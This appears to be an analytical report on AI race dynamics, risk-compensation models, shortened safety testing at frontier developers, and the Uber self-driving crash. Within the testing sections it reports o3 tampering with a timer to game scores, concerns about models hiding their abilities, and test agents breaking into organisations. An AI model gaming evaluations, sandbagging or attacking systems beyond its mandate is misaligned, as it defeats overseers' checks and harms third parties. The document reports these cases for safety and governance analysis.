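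The improvement has to be large, though. Testing pays only if its total cost falls below $15 million, or 37.5% of the original. If research halves both costs, the total is still $20 million, and both firms still skip testing. Research that only speeds up the tests has to cut the delay by more than five-sixths. If the rival is so close that the original delay would cost $120 million in sales, even the fourfold improvement is too small.

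Smaller improvements may still help if developers don't decide this way. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes developers who will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety and who choose precautions by how much safety they gain for what they give up. A developer that always sets aside $5 million for safety could buy twice as much testing when the price halves. But Redwood Research cautions that developers do not necessarily choose precautions by this measure.

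### Spending the extra safety on a riskier product

The calculation also assumes that firms keep selling the same model. Suppose each firm could instead release a more ambitious model with four times the accident risk, 8% without tests and 2% with them. A firm that did so would take $30 million in sales from a rival that sells the ordinary model.

Before the research, neither firm would release the ambitious model, because releasing it untested would add $60 million to the firm's own expected accident costs and testing it would cost $40 million. Once tests are cheap, a tested ambitious model adds only $15 million to those costs compared with a tested ordinary one, so each firm releases it whatever its rival does. Neither gains sales. Customers get a more capable model, but the risk from each firm's model is still 2%, the same as before the research.

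This is an extreme case of risk compensation, in which people take more risks when an activity becomes safer. The best-known evidence comes from cars. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) found signs that American drivers had taken more risks since safety regulation began. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) reports Peltzman's conclusion that more deaths among people outside the car offset the lives saved inside it. If Peltzman was right, regulation turned some product accidents into third-party accidents, in the terms used for AI.

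Later researchers mostly found a smaller effect. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found some extra risk-taking, but the direct benefits of the safety devices appeared to "swamp" it. In *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, Garbacz (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most tests had found some offsetting but had used aggregate data. Totals for a whole country cannot easily show whether the drivers of safer cars were the ones taking more risks.

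Most drivers aren't competing with one another, so Formula One may be a closer comparison. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that racing drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. From 1963 to 1973, safety changes on average left the number of driver casualties unchanged. The drivers responded more strongly to changes that made a crash less likely to kill them. The study covers one sport in one decade, and a driver risks his own life, which an AI company does not. Still, it shows that competitors can offset the whole benefit of a safety improvement by taking more risks.

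### The safety-performance tradeoff

Robert Trager and four co-authors, including Dafoe, built a model of risk compensation in AI. Modeling Cooperation turned it into a web app and explains it in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. In the model, each company chooses a point on a curve where more performance means less safety. A breakthrough raises the curve, so a company that kept the same performance would be safer. But the company can instead move along the curve to a more powerful and riskier system. When companies compete, this can erase the whole safety benefit.

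But safety improvements always reduce risk if companies have reached a performance boundary, beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive, because they can't trade the extra safety for performance. In the invented example, reaching the boundary would mean that no firm could build the more ambitious model. Small safety insights may have no effect until the cost of alignment falls far enough for companies to reach the boundary.

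Oddly, this implies that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already at the boundary, while more cautious ones have room to become less cautious. Modeling Cooperation adds that the boundary might move if safety research helps people invent more powerful systems, in which case companies would offset some of the safety gain. It also found cases in which a safety improvement raises total risk, but considers them highly unlikely in practice because they require very restrictive assumptions.

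The post lists three further ways to reduce risk in the model, which depend on who receives a safety improvement and what kind of system it works on. The first is to find safety methods that do not scale up to higher-performing systems, since these give companies less reason to build such systems. The second is to improve only the leader's safety. The third is to improve the laggard's safety, which can work if the leader is at the performance boundary.

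Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use formulas to study what happens when computing power gets cheaper. A company divides its computing power between safety, *X*ₛ, and performance, *X*ₚ. Its performance *p* and its odds *s* of avoiding a disaster are

*p* = *B* *X*ₚ^*β*

*s* = *A* *X*ₛ^*α* / *p*^*θ*

The constants *A* and *B* measure how productive each kind of spending is, and *α* and *β* measure how well it scales. The exponent *θ* measures the safety tax, or how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Doubling both kinds of computing multiplies the odds of safety by 2^(*α* − *θβ*). If *α* and *β* are both 0.5, the odds fall by 16% when *θ* is 1.5 but rise by 19% when *θ* is 0.5.

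So when identical companies compete, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, and less likely if it is smaller. Methods that keep working as systems become more powerful reduce *θ*, so they could make growth in computing lower the risk of disaster instead of raising it. Jensen and colleagues say that *θ* might even be negative where only safe systems sell well, and give self-driving cars as an example.

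They also find that a large enough subsidy to a single company can make a disaster as unlikely as one likes, because the company gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. But subsidising a company that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its competitors often makes everyone less safe.

### Racing against a safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose how fast their capability grows, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum), and can change that speed at any time. The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that alignment research or society's institutions can currently handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

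Let *D* be how far the more capable firm is above the threshold. The hazard, which is the rate at which disasters occur, is

*λ*(*D*) = 0 if *D* ≤ 0

*λ*(*D*) = *λ*₀ + *φ*(*D*) if *D* > 0

Here *λ*₀ is any sudden increase in danger when a firm crosses the threshold, and *φ* is the further danger from going beyond it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at a proportional rate *α*, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers that profit at a smaller rate *β*.

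Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. Firms that race always develop at full speed. Under pacing, firms that are level with each other develop at full speed up to the threshold, then advance only as fast as the threshold rises. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it catches up, but if they are far above it, they race because they would lose too much by waiting. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader chooses how far to go before waiting for it.

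The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable to a firm as the actual, changing hazard does.

| Effective hazard | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing |
| From (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to (1 − *g*)*α* | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth two firms get when both race instead of pacing. The upper cutoff is the extra growth one firm gets by racing instead of pacing while its rival doesn't change course. Both cutoffs fall as *g* rises, because a firm that keeps to the threshold then gives up less growth.

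Suppose the hazard is 0.3 everywhere above the threshold, with *α* = 2 and *β* = 1. If safety advances at half the maximum development speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the firms race. At 80% of maximum speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and either outcome is possible. At 90%, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2 and racing is no longer an equilibrium, so faster safety research is enough to end the race in this example.

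Faster safety research may not be enough to stop the race if danger instead grows in proportion to distance above the threshold, so that *λ*(*D*) = *κD*. Racing firms then pull away from the threshold more slowly when safety research is faster, which makes the race less dangerous and weakens the reason to stop. With the same *α* and *β* and a discount rate of 3, as in the paper's examples, racing is an equilibrium for values of *κ* up to about 7.5 when *g* is 0.5, and up to about 4.8 when *g* is 0.9. As *g* approaches 1, this limit falls only to 4. If *κ* is 3, racing remains an equilibrium however close safety research comes to the maximum development speed, although faster safety research still lowers the danger.

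When the effective hazard is strictly between the cutoffs, both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring this about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced too. Better safety research can bring the firms into this middle region, but each firm then needs a reason to believe that the other will pace too.

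Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that uses new models internally before releasing them could race unnoticed and build a lasting lead. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard always stays below the upper cutoff, pacing survives only if the period of internal use is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators who track internal progress could help.

All of this assumes that safety research advances at the same speed whether or not the firms race. *Against racing to AGI* gives a reason to doubt this. AI systems themselves help with safety research, so if developers move twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use AI at each level of capability. Competition also draws people and AI systems into capability work. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, racing would then lower *g*, which would make racing more attractive.

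### Gan's estimate of what a faster race gives back

Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* puts illustrative numbers on these effects. In its model, three companies divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research receives 5%, and each company chooses how much to put into capability research. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up over time and lowers the hazard, so slower development can be safer.

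In the baseline, the companies put 50% of their computing power into capability research, finish the period in 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 5.8%.

To explain the gap, Gan calculates how much an extra month must reduce the cumulative hazard before a company accepts the delay. (If the cumulative hazard is *H*, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).) Companies acting together accept the month if it reduces *H* by at least *r*, the monthly discount rate, which is 0.25%. A racing company requires a reduction of

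*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of companies, *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value, and *κ* now measures how strongly arriving early improves a company's chance of winning the prize. In the baseline this comes to about 8.3%. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points, and another 0.5 points arise because each company counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds. The contest for the prize accounts for the remaining 7.5.

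How much of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and coordination comes from the contest depends on which cause one removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap. If each company already counts all the hazard it adds, removing the contest closes only the last 39%. The average of the two figures is 65%.

Gan then raises every company's safety share to 25%. The companies respond by increasing capability research to 75% of their computing power, which leaves nothing for customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75.0% to 53.6%. If the companies also coordinate their speed, the chance falls to 4.1%. Almost all of that difference comes from speed, since the chance is already 5.8% when they coordinate and keep the original 5% safety share. Gan therefore argues that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, would not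 slow the race.

More productive safety research, where each month of work produces more knowledge, is closer to what the fifth premise is about. The table shows the chance of catastrophe in that case.

| Knowledge produced per month | If companies kept their original speed | After companies speed up | With coordinated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 1.25 times as much | 63.0% | 66.1% | 4.9% |
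| 1.5 times as much | 51.1% | 59.1% | 4.3% |
| Twice as much | 31.6% | 44.0% | 3.5% |

The faster race gives back between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. Risk compensation is substantial here, but most of the benefit survives.

These percentages are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed other inputs, such as the size of the prize. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose to put 50% of their computing power into capability research. The contest's large role therefore follows partly from that setting.

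| Change to the baseline | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance with coordinated speed | Share of the gap closed by removing the contest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 5.8% | 91% |
| Full-speed catastrophe risk of 25% | 25% | 3.8% | 69% |
| Full-speed period of 36 months | 75% | 3.8% | 92% |
| Prize worth 25% of industry value instead of 50% | 49% | 5.8% | 86% |

Coordination is safer in every row, but its advantage shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21 when the full-speed risk is 25%. In that case, the contest accounts for only 44% of the gap, averaged over both orders of removal. The baseline race cannot occur if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 12%, because no strength of contest would then lead companies to choose the 50% share.

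The coordinated result also requires companies to cut capability research to 0.06% of their computing power and wait more than four years longer than they would in the race. If they accept at most 12 months of extra delay, the best common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe only to 47%. Doubling the productivity of safety research reduces it to 44% without any rule. In Gan's baseline, then, a large technical advance reduces the risk slightly more than a one-year slowdown, but far less than a four-year slowdown.

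## Reports of shortened safety testing at AI companies

The argument's fourth premise, that rivals skip precautions, is partly a claim about what companies have already done. Since 2024, staff and outside testers have repeatedly complained that developers rush their safety tests, and some of the developers' own documents support these complaints. Showing that a company tested a model quickly is much easier than showing why it did so. Many of these tests looked for misuse risks, such as help with biological weapons, but a rushed schedule also leaves less time to find accident risks.

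### One week for GPT-4o

In May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, the first major model to go through the company's new tests for catastrophic risks. That summer, three unnamed people told the Washington Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests. OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date, and testers fitted the evaluations into a single week. The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

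This case is unusually well supported because a representative of the team responsible, also unnamed, confirmed to the Post that the evaluations took a week. He called the timing "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete them. He said the team had rehearsed and had human evaluators standing by in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Company leaders had also agreed to launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the results were alarming. The analysis was the weak point, since the team warned OpenAI's safety advisers that they would have limited time to study the results.

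OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future. Two former employees made broader complaints under their own names. Leike, who resigned days after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders described a pattern of rushed safety work before shipping dates, but he had left in February, so he can't have been describing GPT-4o's final tests.

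The week of testing covered only catastrophic risks. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen quotes OpenAI's statement that outside red-teamers worked on versions of GPT-4o from early March, about two and a half months before launch. Staff had expected the model to pass, and nobody quoted in the Post's article identified a danger that the tests missed or blamed a rival's release for the launch date.

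### Six months for GPT-4 and days for o3

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its recent models. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months, and TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports that testers found some of its dangers only after two months. People involved in testing the new o3 model complained of less thorough work and too few resources, according to The Decoder. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that one tester called the haste "reckless".

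The report is hard to dismiss as one person's grievance because it draws on eight sources inside and outside the company. But the sources were anonymous, and the best-known critic to speak by name, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had left in 2024, before o3's tests.

The comparison between six months and a few days may also be uneven, because the six months may cover a whole testing programme and the "days" one team's time with a model. miclchen notes that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its release, but found no statement of how long they had access to the model.

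At least one outside group, METR, had more than a few days to test o3. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini puts METR's evaluation at 15 days, and METR's own report puts it at three weeks. METR found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of all its attempts at tasks. When the task was to make a piece of software run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by altering the timer so that it recorded an implausibly short time.

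So a short evaluation can catch a common fault, though it could easily miss a rare one.

### Skipped tests and earlier versions

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had left out some tests. Someone who wanted to misuse a model could fine-tune it by training it further on specialised material such as biology. Evaluators can do this first to see how dangerous the model becomes. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI had committed to such tests but had run them only on older, less capable models.

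Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that the company might be underestimating the worst risks by skipping these tests, Outsource Accelerator reports. OpenAI revised its safety framework a few days later, and Adler said the new version no longer required tests of fine-tuned models (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI replied that no common standard requires fine-tuning, and that the company follows best practice and documents what it does. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

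Outsiders can partly check this complaint because OpenAI publishes safety reports. In the o3-mini report, The Decoder found a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. Fine-tuning tests mainly guard against misuse, so the omission is better evidence about OpenAI's willingness to drop tests than about accident risk.

A former technical employee also complained that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through development, and then released a later version. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. OpenAI's documents confirm the practice. METR evaluated earlier checkpoints of both GPT-4.5 and o3, although OpenAI says that outside assessors also received o3's launch candidates.

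Whether this matters depends on what changed between the checkpoint and the released version. OpenAI could settle the question for any particular model by running the same tests on both and publishing the results.

### Models released before their safety reports

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) says that Google had promised such reports at the White House in 2023 and made similar pledges at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested the model before release and that a report was on its way. It published a six-page card three weeks after the launch and a longer report in late June.

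That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". The company replied that it was honouring its commitments and that its testers included UK AISI (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). But Google had told Time magazine that it shared the model with AISI only after the March release. PauseAI, the campaign group that published the letter, says Google updated the model's card in April to mention outside testers but did not name them.

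According to a chronology in Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI*, OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool on 2 February 2025 before publishing a safety report. The report followed some weeks later. In April, OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that its reasoning models did better on many benchmarks and GPT-4.1 was therefore "not a frontier model". This is a fair reason to worry less about dangerous abilities, since stronger models have already gone through those tests, but a weaker one to worry less about accidents, because a less capable model can still have new faults.

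Anyone can verify these cases by comparing two dates, but they show less about testing than the anonymous complaints would if true, because a company can finish its tests and still publish late. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 1,493 developer-reported evaluation results and found that 87% appeared with the model and 13% afterwards. The later reports tended to be more comprehensive, so developers may have used some of the delay to write a better document, but customers had already chosen their models without it. The count also doesn't show how many tests developers never ran.

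### How long outside evaluators had

Evaluators and developers sometimes disclose how long an outside test lasted. The closest thing to a dataset is miclchen's collection, which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 compiled and miclchen spot-checked. The table shows a selection from it.

| Release | Model | Evaluator | Time for the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview | METR | 6 days |
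| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | About a week |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 8 days |
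| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. No evaluation in the table lasted that long, although METR first received a version of GPT-5 four weeks before the model's release. The table excludes evaluations whose length nobody disclosed, so those it includes may not be typical. It also excludes the developers' own tests.

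METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days in September 2024 to three weeks in August 2025, then fell to two weeks that November, so these figures do not show a steady decline. METR's evaluation of o3, during the period the Financial Times described, was longer than its two previous evaluations of OpenAI's models in the table.

METR's access also improved. For GPT-5, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning, which caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR called this evaluation "a big step forward". OpenAI says it also gave outside testers versions of the model with fewer safeguards and some of its internal results.

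This kind of access can matter as much as time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a minimum level of access at which evaluators have at least 20 business days but can only send the model prompts and read its answers, and get little other information. Even with that much time, this level provides only basic assurance. After testing o3, METR thought that reliably detecting whether a model is deliberately hiding its abilities would probably require analyzing its internal reasoning.

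The record at Anthropic looks worse. The company described the arrangements for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". For Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research received a first version on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment, as Anthropic disclosed in its system card. Apollo's decision is the clearest documented case of a named evaluator leaving a safety question unanswered because answering it would have taken too long, though Anthropic may have had good answers from its internal tests.

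### How much automation explains

OpenAI's main reply to the Financial Times was that automation had made its tests more efficient. In principle, this could explain a very large cut in calendar time. Two hundred automated testers running around the clock work as many hours in just over a day as five people work in six months. If the automated testers are as good as the people, a week of testing in 2025 could be far more thorough than six months of testing in 2022 and 2023.

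Automation helps most with tests that already exist. Automated tests can run thousands of known attacks on a model overnight, and OpenAI can repeat them all after every change to the model. But new kinds of danger require new tests, and Apollo's decision on Opus 4.6 suggests that designing one could take longer than the schedule allowed.

People also need time to decide what the results mean. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting on chemical and biological tests, developers should state how long their safety teams had to consider the results before release. Full credit requires at least a rough figure, such as a number of days. By that standard, GPT-4o's one-week schedule was a problem mainly because its advisers had limited time with the results, and less because the tests were short.

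Automation does not address the complaint that OpenAI left out fine-tuning tests. For the tests it did run, OpenAI could support its reply by publishing the number of trials, the hours of work and the faults found for both GPT-4 and o3. If the automated tests of o3 covered everything that people had checked in GPT-4 and found at least as many planted faults, the shorter schedule would reflect a better testing method.

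### Complaints from the autumn of 2026

By late 2026, critics were paying more attention to models that companies used internally before testing was complete. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, describes a 29 September briefing by Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at GovAI. Chan said that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and often run without safeguards. He thought this might have contributed to recent incidents but did not point to a specific one. He also suspected that developers' published evaluations did not represent the conditions in which they used their models.

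OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted part of this. OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off in the test during which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the monitoring used on public versions when they broke into three organisations. Developers may have reasons other than haste for testing without safeguards. To find out the most harm a model could do, they have to let it try, and a model that refuses every dangerous request will look less capable than it is. That justifies switching off refusals, but not leaving the agents poorly monitored or contained.

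*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article from September, makes the case that money drives the haste. OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and investors would expect a steady supply of better models. Kokotajlo told Axios that he did not believe AI could be scaled up safely. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, disagreed and said that human willpower could find a way. The article gives a plausible motive for cutting tests but no evidence of a specific instance.

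Two months later, more than two dozen unnamed sources told Axios about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) also reports that researchers and employees feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and gave the example of a recent model whose training it had delayed while it improved security.

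The number of sources is good evidence that the worry is widespread, but it concerns decisions that executives had not yet made about unreleased models. The sources also disagreed about the remedy. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Those who say that nobody knows how to control the most advanced models dispute the argument's first premise, since longer testing would confirm the danger without removing it.

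### What would show that competition caused a cut

Several people have blamed competition. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times's sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nolan and Kahn that companies which failed to publish their safety reports were "clearly releasing models too quickly in their competitive rush", though he was judging from outside the companies. Nolan and Kahn also mention the Trump administration's lighter approach to regulation, which may have led companies to expect less trouble if they broke a promise.

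One person who tested o3 gave a slightly different reason, which Outsource Accelerator quotes: "Because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." But demand makes delay costly mainly when a rival can serve customers first, as in the invented example. If customers have nowhere else to go, most will still be there next month.

Better records could separate the possible causes, because each would leave a different pattern.

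| Possible cause | What testing records would show |
|---|---|
| Better tools | Shorter tests once new tools arrive, with the same coverage, however close the rivals are |
| Less need | Shorter tests for minor upgrades, but full tests for major new models |
| Competition | Shorter or fewer tests when a rival is close, even for major new models |

The known cases suggest different causes. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 is consistent with the model needing less testing. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, a new flagship model, which fits competition better but could also reflect an ordinary scheduling problem. The causes can also combine, since a company may automate its tests because rivals have forced it to move faster. The fourth premise depends mainly on whether the company dropped any check it would have run without a close rival.

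Release dates show how crowded the market is, but not how long any developer spent on safety tests. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) calculated that a researcher who picked a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next model from any of the developers it covered. An evaluation of 20 business days takes about 28 calendar days, so a competitor would often release a model before the evaluation ended.

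A surprise release by a rival would provide a better comparison. Suppose a company has one model due in two weeks and another due in six months, and a competitor launches something better. If the company then cuts the first model's planned tests without changing its tools or its opinion of the risk, competition is the most likely reason. Researchers would need to know how much testing the company planned and how much it did, but companies rarely publish either.

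The most direct evidence that competition shortens safety testing would be an internal message ordering an earlier launch because of a rival and listing the tests to drop. The GPT-4o case comes closest because leaders set the launch date and testers had to fit their work to it, but the Post's sources did not explain why the leaders chose that date.

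## What investigations of real accidents blame

An accident investigation can show which precaution would have prevented the harm and why nobody took it. Testing schedules show how long developers looked for faults, but seldom why they stopped. There may have been no known method that would have worked, in which case the remedy is research. The developer may have known of a method and not used it, as the fourth premise predicts, although rivalry is only one possible reason. Or using the method may have been nobody's job, in which case someone inside or outside the company needs to be given it.

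Investigations can show whether accidents happened for lack of better engineering, but not how often engineering succeeds, because nobody investigates the accidents it prevents.

### Two accounts of the Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe blame the fact that the emergency brake was switched off. They say the car detected her early enough for the brake to have prevented the crash. The engineers had switched it off because they feared that oversensitive brakes would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

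Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in February 2019, nine months before the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, adopted its final report. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) confirms that the car detected Herzberg early, 5.6 seconds before the impact and about 350 feet away. But the software did not detect that she was in danger until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

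| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
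| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but she was now partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its past movements. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier movements. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

By then it was too late to stop within the limits Uber had set. The software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared and increase its braking by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. It therefore needed 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, but the crash was 1.2 seconds away. Uber had also programmed it to wait one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If a crash was still unavoidable after that second, the software sounded an alarm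 and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the crash in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. These results may be somewhat optimistic, since Volvo assumed perfect sensors and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the top speed at which the system could protect pedestrians.

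Zwetsloot and Dafoe were right that emergency braking was off, because Volvo's system was disabled and Uber's software would not brake hard for a crash it could not avoid. They were also right that the car detected Herzberg seconds before the crash, though Uber's software could not have used that time without knowing where she was going.

The NTSB records different reasons for the decisions about braking. Uber said it had added the one-second wait because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently when it didn't need to. Uber and Volvo both said their systems could not run at the same time, because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Worry about false alarms is close to worry about oversensitive brakes, and a car that brakes unnecessarily is both dangerous and embarrassing. But the NTSB's formal findings and statement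 of probable cause mention neither competitors nor the chief executive, so they neither support nor contradict the claim about pressure.

### The operator, the company and the state

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing causes, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department, as further factors.

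Green's *Death By Uber 4* calls it inexplicable that the NTSB ranked the operator first among the causes and treated Uber as only a contributor, since drivers inevitably lose vigilance on a route they have completed dozens of times. The operator had completed this one 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation, so the dispute is mostly about how to rank the causes. In Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019), NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt comes closer to Green's view, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that did not put safety first. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had used almost the same image nine months earlier.

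The organisation had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division, and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, after a new tablet simplified the second person's work. Uber told the NTSB that this let it run more test cars. A camera filmed the operators, and although managers seldom checked the recordings, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber therefore knew that operators were using phones, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash.

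Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing self-driving cars. Under an order issued 17 days before the crash, the state asked companies for a written statement of compliance, but only for cars with nobody inside, and the transport department had no process for checking the statements. Federal guidance encouraged but did not require companies to submit a safety self-assessment. Uber submitted one in November 2018, more than seven months after the crash.

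### Why several safeguards were missing at once

Known methods could have addressed most of these causes, but Uber did not use them. When it resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it had changed its radars' frequency so that Volvo's braking system could stay on. The new software kept its record of an object's movements, allowed for people crossing the road anywhere, and braked hard even when that could only make a crash less severe. Each car again had two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime when the one in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds. In Uber's own simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

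None of these repairs needed a scientific advance. Even without hindsight, Uber had good reason to foresee this fault. It trained operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such people.

Either better software or Volvo's brakes would probably have prevented this crash, so a purely technical remedy could have been enough. This counts against the strong reading of "not sufficient". An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash too, so it does not point to a single missing remedy. The question is why all of these safeguards were missing together.

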